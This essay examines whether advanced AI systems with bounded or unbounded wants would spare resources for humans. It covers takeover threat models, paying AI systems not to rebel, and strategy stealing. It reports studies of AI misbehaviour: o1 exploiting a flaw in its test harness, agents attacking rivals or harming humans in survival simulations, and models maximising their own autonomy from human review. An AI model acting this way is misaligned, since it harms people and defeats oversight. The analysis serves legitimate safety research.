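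They would also have to decide whether to pool their property. If 100 people divide that 1% equally and compete separately with m at 2, their combined share is a hundredth of what it would be if they pooled it. Pooling would avoid that loss, but it would put everything they own under one manager, and a disloyal manager could take it all.

If the AI system owns the resources itself, diminishing returns protect its holdings from rivals but give people no claim on them. The system could stop supporting people and keep everything it had, and it would then grow slightly faster.

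## Would AI systems with bounded wants leave resources for people?

Whether an AI system would stop supporting people in order to grow slightly faster depends on how much it wants the extra growth. Someone who has just eaten a large dinner won't fight a neighbour for more food, and an AI system might similarly reach a point where it has little desire for more energy and chips.

### Wants with a ceiling

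Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Faced with a gamble, a system with such preferences chooses the option with the highest average utility. Its wants are bounded if utility approaches a ceiling as resources grow. A simple example is

U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k)

where x is the amount the system holds and k is now the scale of its wants, no longer the cost of attack. A system with k units has 63% of the maximum utility. With 5k it has 99.3%, and with 20k it is only two billionths short. Under linear utility (U = x), by contrast, the millionth unit matters as much as the first. Under logarithmic utility (U = ln x), each doubling adds the same amount, so extra units matter less and less, but there is no ceiling.

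Suppose people hold 1% as many resources as an AI system does. Taking those resources would raise the system's utility by 1% if its utility were linear in resources. A system with bounded utility that already held 20k would gain only about four ten-billionths of its maximum utility.

An AI system that cared only about satisfying its bounded wants would still take people's share of resources if it could do so safely, because it would gain at least slightly. It would spend half a unit of resources to take one unit, no matter how much it already had. Bounded wants therefore protect people only if taking their share would put something much larger at risk, or if the system has another reason to leave it alone.

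The table shows the effect of risk, assuming a successful attack adds 1% to the system's holdings and a failed one halves them.

| Utility | What the system holds | Attack is not worthwhile if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any amount | 2% |
| Logarithmic | Any amount | 1.4% |
| Bounded | k | 1.5% |
| Bounded | 10k | 0.06% |
| Bounded | 20k | 0.0008% |

Under this formula, a bounded system's caution depends on how much it could lose compared with k, not on its wealth alone. If it could lose 10k, it refuses any gamble with more than about a 1-in-22,000 chance of failure, even if the prize is the whole universe. If both the loss and the prize are a hundredth of k, it gambles almost as readily as a linear system.

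The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, says that prosperity makes neighbours more rewarding to rob but also gives people less use for what they could steal. He argues from evidence about people that the second effect is stronger, because people become satisfied quickly enough. In the table's example, if everyone becomes ten times richer, the threshold falls from 1.5% to 0.06% for a bounded system that began with k, but does not change for linear or logarithmic ones. So prosperity makes this kind of attack less attractive only if wants level off faster than a logarithm. Assadi warns that people's quick satisfaction is a feature of present human psychology and could change.

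### A very small amount of kindness

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses goals that modest resources can satisfy. Systems with such goals could all have nearly everything they wanted and still leave most of the universe unused. But they would also need some reason to let people use what was left.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, has argued in online discussions that a very weak reason might be enough for AI systems to leave resources for people. An AI system might care about people just enough to give up a trillionth of its resources for them. A trillionth of the world's output is a little over $100 a year, and people routinely give up more than that for causes they hardly think about. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 20 times the energy people use today.

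However, this much kindness would not be enough to leave Earth its sunlight, which is about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. A linear system would spare that sunlight only once it controlled about 450 stars like the Sun. The same kindness protects people more when a system's wants are bounded. To a system that already has 20k, everything else in the universe is worth only two billionths of its maximum utility. If it values people's survival at three billionths of that maximum, it will leave them alone even when it could take everything without risk.

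Combining concern for human welfare with risk aversion could also be dangerous. The utility function has an upper limit but no lower limit, so a terrible outcome can outweigh any number of good ones. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) describe a highly risk-averse system that cares only about human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny chance of an even worse fate. They recommend that respect for rules and instructions limit any such concern for welfare.

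### Paying systems that want little

Thornley and MacAskill want AI companies to train systems to have bounded wants, so that people can afford to pay them not to rebel. They use the same formula, and in their main example k is $100. Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and gets nothing if it fails. People offer to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. It should cooperate if

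0.51 × U(payment) > 0.50

This requires a payment worth 98% of the maximum utility, which is a little under 4k, or about $394 if k is $100. A company could provide this by paying a wage of about 10 cents a day. If k were $1 million, the payment would be about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for a very capable worker. But people would have to offer more than half the universe to a system whose utility is linear in resources, even if it were certain of being paid.

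Making k as small as possible would cause a different problem, because a system that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

Some wants might be satisfied without money. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a system whose main unintended want is a high score on its tasks. A developer could promise it nearly the highest score as long as it didn't behave dangerously. Mallen compares this want to hunger, which is harmless when people can buy food but may drive them to steal when they can't. However, it is difficult to find out what a system wants. When Mallen tried part of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences, though in one trial it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

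These deals work only with systems that might fail if they tried to take over. Thornley and MacAskill accept that a system almost certain of success would reject the payment, and Mallen expects the method to fail once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that powerful systems that want more as the stakes grow would ignore modest offers, so it proposes deals with earlier, weaker systems.

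In a multipolar economy, other bidders could make offers too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a bounded system cares more about a promise's reliability than its size. If it thinks people are 51% likely to pay and a rival is 50% likely, it will choose $394 from people over the whole universe from the rival. But if it trusted the rival slightly more, the rival could hire it away for a few hundred dollars, and people could not win it back with any amount of money.

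### More resources as insurance

A system may have all it wants and still worry about losing it. Bostrom gave the example of an AI that wants to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it might use ever more resources to check.

Among competitors, a system with bounded wants could have more reason to take people's resources for defence than for its other wants. Suppose that a system with 20k faces a 1% chance of losing everything, and that spending the people's share on defences would reduce this chance to 0.999%. The reduction is worth a hundred-thousandth of the system's maximum utility, which is more than 25,000 times what it would gain from spending the same resources on its other wants.

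But attacking people is also risky. If the system had more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing everything by attacking, the extra defences would not be worth it. People would be safest if they could punish an attack but had no means or wish to start one. If people had a 0.1% chance of destroying the system, it would have a reason to attack whenever it was more than 99.9% sure of surviving.

Thornley and MacAskill consider a related worry that a risk-averse system might take over to protect its projects from unpredictable events in the distant future. They calculate that a slightly larger payment outweighs this motive. They assume that the system has something to fear from rebelling. Rivals that keep building weapons are a harder problem because each new weapon gives even a satisfied system a reason to acquire more for its defence.

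### One unbounded want among many

The best-known argument against expecting AI systems to leave people any resources is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Leaving a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would give up less than a billionth of the energy, but Yudkowsky answers that people who can easily afford something may still not buy it. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77, and he won't send that to every stranger who asks.

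People could not rely on trade either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the law does not guarantee that the weaker partner can earn enough to live. Horses could still do useful work after cars became common, but that work was often worth less than their hay. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to get more from Earth's sunlight by using it itself than by leaving it to people and buying what they make.

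Whether AI systems would leave resources for people depends on whether they care about people, not on the size of the solar system. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts in total, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system that cared about people could keep them alive even if it had no other planets to use. One reply to the comparison with Arnault is that a system might be kind enough to give people a trillionth of its resources, but Yudkowsky thinks any particular cause is unlikely to receive even a small gift. If Arnault gave $77 each to randomly chosen causes, he would run out of money before making three billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. AI systems trained on human writing may be more likely to care about people than about a random cause, though this doesn't guarantee that they will.

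Bounded wants might not help if a system has even one want without a bound. In Yudkowsky's example, training gives a system a hundred different wants, one of which it can always satisfy a little better by using more energy. That one is enough to make it surround the Sun. Suppose that

U(x) = 0.99 × (1 − e^(−x/k)) + 0.01 × x/T

where T is the Sun's whole output and is ten trillion times k. Until the system holds about 35k, the bounded part gives it most of its reasons to acquire more. After that the linear part takes over, although it makes up only 1% of the total, and it wants everything else the Sun produces.

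The bounded part still makes the system cautious, because the system would lose nearly all its utility if it lost everything. It would not risk everything for control of the Sun unless it was at least 99% sure of winning. Mallen makes a similar point about a system that is 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once the 90% is satisfied, the ambitious 10% determines what the system does, except that the system still strongly wants to avoid getting caught.

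Kindness can also outweigh a weak unbounded want more easily. In the example, taking Earth's sunlight would add only about five trillionths to the system's utility. If the system valued people's survival at more than that, it would surround the Sun but leave a gap for Earth.

Yudkowsky also argues that companies will train AI systems to be persistent, because persistent systems solve harder problems and earn more. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. Instead of giving up, it found a flaw in the test's own software, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer.

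Thornley and MacAskill reply that utility describes which gambles a system prefers, not how hard it works. A hedge fund can use well-designed bonuses to get cautious traders to take risks with its money. Similarly, a company might be able to profit from AI systems that work hard but want little for themselves. This is less comforting if the company's own wants are unbounded, since the systems would then work hard to expand the company.

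### Satisfied systems among growing ones

Satisfied AI systems have little reason to grow, but that won't stop other systems from growing. Suppose that nine tenths of all resources belong to systems that stop growing, while the systems that own the other tenth double their resources every year. After ten years, the growing systems have more than 99% of everything. The satisfied systems have lost nothing so far, but they are now much smaller than the growing ones.

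Even if satisfied systems keep investing, their caution would be a handicap in a competition. Thornley and MacAskill count it as a safety advantage that their risk-averse AIs would be very reluctant to buy risky assets, and so could hardly grow rich enough to take over. If a risky asset returned 5% a year more than a safe one on average, with typical swings of 20%, an investor with the bounded utility function would put about 1.25k into it, however rich it was. With 20k, that is about 6% of its wealth. An investor with logarithmic utility would borrow to put in 125% of its wealth, and would grow about 2.8 percentage points a year faster. The bounded investor's wealth would halve relative to the other's in about 25 years.

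However, selection does not necessarily favour linear wants. Suppose a gamble doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it the other 40%. A linear system stakes everything every time, so it has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds. A logarithmic system stakes a fifth of its wealth each time and typically grows by 2% a round. A million linear systems gambling independently could do very well as a group for a while, but after 27 rounds only about one would be left. In the long run, the most successful investors would probably take risks much as a logarithmic system does. They would avoid reckless wars, but they would always want more, and in the example above they would still take people's resources if the chance of failure was below 1.4%.

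Companies also select among AI systems. Yudkowsky expects that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Governments could ban ambitious systems, but a ban would require the strong coordination that bounded wants are supposed to make unnecessary.

A satisfied system might also create an unsatisfied one. Yudkowsky's example is a lazy system that builds a hard-working successor to save itself effort. This is a serious problem for a satisficer, a system that accepts any result above some threshold, because building a successor that wants everything may easily meet the threshold. A system with a bounded utility function still prefers the best available option, so it would build an ambitious helper only if the help was worth the risk of the helper turning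 on it.

Thornley and MacAskill also see no reason for such a system to argue itself out of its preferences. Some cautious investors reject a single gamble but accept a hundred like it, because the wins and losses tend to average out. By contrast, if a system with this utility function rejects each of a set of independent gambles, it also rejects the whole set, so many copies of it would have no reason to agree to gamble more boldly together. Keeping these preferences does not, however, stop rivals with other preferences from growing faster.

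### What current models do with gambles

Researchers have begun to measure AI models' attitudes to risk, usually by asking them to choose between a gamble and a certain payment. The smallest certain payment that a model accepts in place of the gamble is its certainty equivalent. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, using gambles with two equally likely outcomes.

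One experiment raised the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. The $10 million gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol would accept a guaranteed $9.2 million or so instead of the gamble, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about $8.5 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 about $7.6 million. All four were more cautious, relative to the stakes, than they were with $10. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, would accept amounts close to the average payoff throughout.

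In place of a gamble with an average payoff of $10 million, a logarithmic system with no other wealth would accept about $8.7 million. A bounded system with k at $100 would accept barely more than $5 million, since either prize would give it all it wanted. To match Claude Opus 5's answers, k would have to be about $25 when the average payoff is $10 and about $8 million when it is $10 million, so no single value of k fits both. If these answers reflect real wants, the models behave more like logarithmic systems than like ones that a few hundred dollars could satisfy.

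Some questions were about power instead of money. In one, the model chose between two sets of rules about how many of its decisions it could make without human review. The risky rules would allow either 80 or 10 in every 100, with equal probability. Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 instead, and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45, in effect treating their own autonomy as a quantity to maximise.

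Newer models were generally closer to neutral about risk than older ones, though Claude Opus 5 shows that this trend is not inevitable. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are increasingly just calculating the average payoff. The experiments used hypothetical payoffs and did not test small chances of enormous prizes, the gambles that matter most for a takeover. They also can't distinguish a dislike of risk from a lack of use for more money.

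Other results suggest that these preferences are not very stable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models tested on investment choices were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Changing the prompt could alter the models' choices in ways that consistent preferences would not allow, and further training could give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

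The hardest part is making risk aversion hold when the stakes are much larger than in training. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. The model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before this training and about two thirds of the time after the two most successful kinds. That is a large change, but a real system that failed to choose the safe option a third of the time would be far too unreliable.

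In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a character instead. They combined statements such as "I am risk-averse" with the formula for bounded utility, and trained four models to behave as if this description were always in their prompt. The two Gemma models learned the behavior almost completely, while the two Qwen models learned much less of it. The larger Gemma model became too cautious when the gamble was only slightly better than the safe choice. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which might make them easier to pay but worse at planning. None had more than 31 billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently.

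### Models that compete to survive

An AI system's choices between imaginary payments may not predict what it does when another system has something it needs. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put AI agents on a grid where they used up energy and died when it ran out. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials.

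The result depended heavily on the wording. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 17% of trials. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had about six trials, so the differences between models are uncertain.

One of the gentler simulations bears more directly on bounded wants. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they settled near the food, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. But the experimenters had imposed the limit on reproduction by capping the population at 60. In a separate test without a cap, agents running another small model reproduced exponentially.

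Abundant resources don't always keep AI agents from harming people. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gave agents the choice of sharing resources fairly or exploiting them in ways that harmed humans. Some models almost never harmed humans, but others did so as many as 36 times in a single simulation, even when resources were abundant.

How AI systems treat each other can depend as much on their instructions as on scarcity. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models spent energy on every word they generated and earned it back by answering exam questions. A model shut down when it ran out, unless another donated some. When told to maximise the group's energy, models revived each other, sometimes shutting down themselves as a result. When each was told to maximise its own, they rarely sabotaged one another directly, but some gave others self-serving advice.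 Each simulation lasted only 30 rounds, and the models could not grow or copy themselves, so there was no selection for ambition.

### How many exceptions are too many?

For bounded wants to protect people without any defences, nearly every powerful system must have bounded wants. Suppose there are 100 powerful systems and each independently has a 99% chance of being bounded. The chance that all of them are bounded is only 37%. That chance would be higher if similar training made the systems turn out alike, as with AI defenders. Copying makes a single exception more serious, because one unbounded system can become thousands.

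Exceptions matter less if the bounded systems can defend what they have, and bounded wants make this easier. A system with 20k can put half of its holdings into defence and lose less than 0.005% of its maximum utility. By the earlier deterrence formula, attacking it is unprofitable if attackers need more than two units to overcome each unit of defence. For a holder that puts only a tenth into defence, the threshold is ten units. This defence would not stop pure expanders that accept large losses, or attackers who could get around it.

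Such a system could also give people half of the 10k left after defence and lose only about 0.7% of its maximum utility. To do so, it would need to value their welfare at more than that. If it valued their welfare at only 0.01%, it would give them at most about 1.2k. Either gift could last as long as the defences held, though it would shrink as a share of the economy as unbounded systems grew.

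## Can systems that favour people compete first and provide for them later?

A system that plans to give away half of its spare resources must first survive long enough to have some. Defences around distant stars and the isolation of galaxy groups protect systems that already have holdings. Until a system has them, any resources it uses for people slow it down. One proposed answer is for the system to behave exactly like a lean system during the contest and start providing for people once its holdings are secure.

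Systems that favour people could provide much more for them by waiting until growth ends. In an earlier example, a system that spent a tenth of its growth on people ended up a twentieth the size of its lean rival. If it had spent nothing on them until growth ended, it would have matched the rival, and a tenth of its income would then have given people 20 times as much. For a system that gives only 1%, waiting raises the final amount by about a third.

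### The argument for waiting

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argued that evolution need not strip away altruism, contrary to the common view. Anyone who plans ahead needs resources, whatever they mean to do with them. A system that aims to fill the universe with happy people will secure a share of the stars first, before a rival takes them all, just as a selfish system would, so selection should not favour one over the other.

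Christiano offers two explanations for why the past looks different. Animals don't plan to have offspring for the sake of some distant aim, so those with strong drives to feed and breed multiply. People plan better but can't copy their values. A foundation, for example, has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values common among the people it can hire. AI systems might both plan far ahead and copy themselves exactly.

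Economists make a similar point about firms. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Armen Alchian's 1950 remark that markets reward the profits a firm actually makes, whatever its motives. A company saving to build hospitals can therefore survive as well as one saving to buy yachts, as long as neither has started spending.

Christiano gave the idea its current name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, an equally large group of humans has a strategy that gains about as much influence. The humans can later use that influence as they like. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of all resources, and people with loyal AI systems control the rest. The people could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can do as well as the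 AI, each should expect 1% of the future, which gives people 99% in total. By the same reasoning, human-sparing systems that start with 10% of resources should expect about 10% of the future, so waiting can preserve their share but doesn't enlarge it.

The name comes from game theory, and the assumption allows people to have the same plan as a rival ready in advance, rather than having to watch the rival and copy its moves. One commenter on the post pointed out that a gunfighter who learns the advantage of shooting first from the opponent's first shot has learned it too late. The same commenter guessed that a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning by surprise attack. Even with the same plan ready, people would have to know there was somebody to attack before they could use it.

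### Losses that a treaty can prevent

Carlsmith separates three things that usually go together today: the labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children benefit. Carlsmith is sure that human labour won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but human values might still compete, because AI systems could do the work on people's behalf, as the guard does for the parents.

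Even with perfectly loyal AI systems, competition could cause two kinds of loss. A treaty could prevent the waste of an ordinary arms race, but not the losses imposed by pure expanders, which value only expansion. A system that wanted to turn every galaxy into paperclips would sign a treaty against burning galaxies for fuel, because it would need them as material. A pure expander might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and would not count that as a loss.

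ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview with Carlsmith, adds that anyone who wants to use the resources is in a weak position to bargain with a system that only wants to expand. Suppose two equal rivals race for 100 units of territory and burn half of it on the way. If both want to use what they win, each gets 25 usable units and would gain from a peaceful split of 50 each. If one counts only the territory it reaches, the race already gives it 50, so it will accept a truce only for more than that. The other side would still get only 25 usable units from racing, so it should be willing to concede anything up to 75. An expander that valued the burning itself would refuse every offer.

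People could try to stop anyone from building a pure expander, which would be much easier before any existed. Carlsmith expects most powerful parties to want this, but finds the necessary controls disturbing, since they might include limits on reproduction, space travel and new technology.

### Advantages that a human-sparing system cannot copy

Rivals less extreme than pure expanders could also have advantages, including in the methods they are willing to use. A system that refuses to lie or steal gives up strategies that its rivals can use, and the most competitive way to organise an economy might involve exploitation or suffering. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers this too short a test to show that nothing crueller could beat them. Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that a rival might choose a cruel method because decent competitors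 wouldn't copy it. Christiano was unsure whether that was possible.

Other advantages come from the weakness of human bodies and minds. A rival can threaten people with a plague, while a system that cares only about paperclips has nobody to protect. If an AI aims to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can also attack it by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by speaking to almost nobody, but few would agree to live that way. Some values may also spread more easily than others. Christiano suggests that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win more converts than a subtle one.

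Recklessness can also be an advantage. Suppose that 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and that the small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't usefully make the same threat, because it has far more to lose. Rivals whose goals fit into a short formula might also merge into a single coalition more easily, while people were still arguing about how to share power.

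A loyal system also works more slowly and less well if it keeps asking people what to do. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A person may see that the opponent is getting better positions but be unable to respond except by handing every move to a program of their own. Christiano replied that an AI could pursue whatever resources its user would value after careful thought, without asking about every step. That might keep it competitive, but people would have to trust its judgement of what they would value.

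A commenter on Carlsmith's talk argued that if the stars go to whoever sends the first probes, people who want to think carefully before launching will lose to those who don't. Launching early would also make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere, such as rules against weapons that could destroy everything.

Christiano thought the biggest danger was that people would fail to build loyal AI at all. Setting that danger aside, he concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point, partly because a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of matching its strategy. One reviewer found his list of ways the assumption could fail so persuasive that they concluded the opposite. Human-sparing systems would also lack the majority's advantage if they were the minority, which seems quite possible in a multipolar economy.

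Carlsmith admits that it is easy to make strategy stealing fail on paper, because a critic can invent a rival with the right advantage. A rival that also had fragile people to protect, or also refused to lie, would have no such advantage. How much these failures matter therefore depends on which systems people actually build.

### Does patience win?

Economists have studied a version of this contest in which nobody fights and owners differ only in how much they save. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) models households that earn the same return on capital but differ in patience and cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital. Later work found exceptions, but the basic mechanism is compounding. If two owners earn the same return, but one spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other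 spends 2%, the second owner's wealth relative to the first's halves about every 70 years. After a thousand years, it is less than a twenty-thousandth of what it was at the start.

Patience can even make up for worse judgement, a result economists trace to *Evolution and market behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992). Suppose two investors bet all their savings each year on the toss of a fair coin. One knows the coin is fair, bets equally on both sides and spends 5% of their wealth a year. The other wrongly puts 60% on heads but spends only 2%. The mistake costs the second investor about 2% a year relative to the first, but the extra saving gains about 3%, so the second investor's relative wealth doubles about every 65 years.

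In practice this kind of selection is slow. Hanson's *Dreamtime Finance* observes that large financial markets have existed for at least a century, yet near-optimal strategies are still far from dominating them. However, human investors die and divide their estates, which AI systems would not have to do.

Christiano finds this hopeful. If whoever cares most about the future ends up controlling it, the desire for a comfortable life now will lose influence, leaving people's hopes for the distant future, which Christiano thinks are mostly altruistic. Christiano acknowledges in the 2013 post that the evidence for this altruism comes largely from academics and intellectuals. In the comments, Christiano put the chance that humanity would carry its values safely through the transition to machine intelligence above 50% but below 90%.

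Human-sparing systems could be the patient ones if they cared about people who will live much later. They would then outgrow lean systems that spent their income on their own projects, but not pure expanders, which also save everything. People would probably be among the impatient. In Becker's model, households that run out of capital still have their wages, but in a fully automated economy such households might have nothing.

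People can also lose a lot of influence at the start if they are less patient than an AI. Suppose an AI with 1% of all resources devotes everything to the long-run future, while people devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI's share of influence over that future then rises to about 9%. Christiano suggests that a majority could recover some of the lost influence by taxing savers, which again assumes that a majority supports values that spare humans.

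Selection for patience also has no natural stopping point. A system that plans to start providing for people in year 1,000 will be smaller in year 10,000 than one that waits until then, so the largest holdings would tend to belong to the systems that plan to wait longest. While resources grow by 3% a year, waiting another year always allows a larger gift. However, the speed of light limits the annual growth rate to 3/t in year t. A system that required at least 0.1% growth to keep waiting would therefore start giving by about year 3,000, but one that accepted any positive return would wait as long as it could still expand.

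### Would the goal survive the contest?

A promise for year 3,000 is useful only if the system still has the goal of keeping it by then. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it could. Writing preserves only a little of what a person knows and wants, but advanced AI could preserve whole minds, and very stable institutions could then pursue almost any set of values. A few spare copies are also enough to protect stored instructions from random damage, as the frontier example showed.

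Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, is more sceptical. Copying protects a goal stored in one place, but the goals of a complex system may be spread across many parts, as they are in a brain or a government. Software is also easy to edit, so AI systems could change their goals much faster than people do. To stay competitive, a system would also have to keep redesigning itself, and exact copying doesn't help with that.

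If each redesign has an independent chance p of spoiling the goal, the chance that the goal survives n redesigns is

(1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, a goal has a 37% chance of surviving a million redesigns and a 0.005% chance of surviving ten million. Yudkowsky, whom Tomasik quotes, concludes that an AI that modifies itself a billion times must prove that each change is correct. Without proofs, a 99% chance of preserving the goal through a billion changes would require p to be at most about one in a hundred billion. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are possible for systems like today's neural networks, whose workings even their developers can't fully explain.

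Careful checking also takes time. Suppose a rival upgrades itself once a year and grows by the same factor each time, while a human-sparing system takes 10% longer because it tests whether each upgrade still cares about people. The careful system completes ten upgrades for every eleven of the rival's, so by the time the rival has grown ten-trillion-fold, the careful system is only about 7% as large. It has spent nothing on people yet, so the whole gap comes from trying to keep its promise to provide for them later.

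Owners can also change a system's goals on purpose. A company that found its AI saving up for strangers would probably retrain it. A company that rewarded only growth might also accidentally weaken the system's concern for people if that concern slowed the system down. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith argues that this concern could weaken even in a superintelligence that knew perfectly well what was right, as long as a weaker desire to do what was right brought some advantage.

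The parts of a single system can also compete with each other. Suppose a system has a thousand equal divisions, each of which reinvests what it earns. If one division skips the checks on its goals and grows 1% a year faster than the others, it will make up half the system after about 700 years, or after about 70 if it grows 10% faster. A headquarters that regularly audited the divisions could catch it, but the audits would use resources and someone would have to audit the headquarters. Carlsmith reports that some pessimists expect competition wherever there is variation to select from, so that ending it completely would require total control at every level. Carlsmith thinks stopping the harmful kinds may be enough.

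Tomasik adds two problems, luck and upheaval, that remain even if every system keeps its goals. An investor who chose Google in the 1990s did much better than one who chose Pets.com, so a set of values can keep its share on average and still lose nearly everything in most outcomes. Political systems from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union eventually collapsed, and wars and revolutions don't destroy property at random, since other powers may single out a large holder because of its size or its values.

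Tomasik also compares people who expect human values to last with a mammal that lived 50 million years ago, noticed that tails were getting longer, and assumed they always would. After billions of years of life on Earth, it would be surprising if this century's values were the ones that lasted. That is a reasonable starting point, but no earlier animal could write down what it wanted or copy its mind. Tomasik is unsure how likely lasting goals are, but leans towards thinking they are hard to achieve. A system's promise to provide for people after a long contest therefore seems uncertain, and less likely to be kept each time the system is redesigned.

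### People cannot wait

Much of what people value could wait. For example, theatres on other worlds would be no worse if a system built them a million years later. But living people need food, clean water, air and a habitable climate continuously. Even if the economy doubled every year, growth around the Sun would take 43 years, and people couldn't go without these things for that long.

A system that cared equally about present and future people might sacrifice everyone now alive if it expected that using all of Earth's sunlight to win the contest would let it support a far larger population afterwards. Such a system could sincerely value human life and still treat today's eight billion people as a lean system would. To protect them, it would have to care about these particular people or follow a rule against letting them die.

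Christiano thinks a loyal AI could, as a last resort, put people into cold storage and revive them later, but that most people would hate this and it almost certainly won't be necessary. Nobody has yet revived a frozen person. Storage would make people much cheaper to keep, but they would depend completely on whoever ran the freezers, and a rival could still threaten to switch the freezers off.

A compromise that takes fewer resources is to keep supplying what people need to stay alive and postpone everything else. Food provides only about 4% of the energy people now use, but growing it takes far more sunlight than that, and crops cover roughly a tenth of the world's land. A system could delay making people rich, but it could not cover all their fields with solar panels for 43 years and then give the fields back. Because this minimum is fixed, it is hardest to meet at the start.

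Caring about living people also makes a system easier to blackmail. If it would give up to 30% of its holdings to save them, a rival who can credibly threaten them can demand almost that much. A system that planned only to create new people later would leave rivals no hostages to threaten, so it would compete better and be much more dangerous to people alive today.

People would also struggle to tell which systems meant to provide for them. Suppose that one in ten systems that appear to spend only on competing is secretly saving to help people later. If it behaves exactly like the other nine, watching them for a century would still leave a one-in-ten chance that any given system is the one saving, and any of the others could make the same promise. Regular support during the contest would be better evidence early on, when it would take a substantial share of a system's income. Once it took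 only a billionth, a system that cared nothing for people could easily provide it to appear caring, though the support would still keep people alive.
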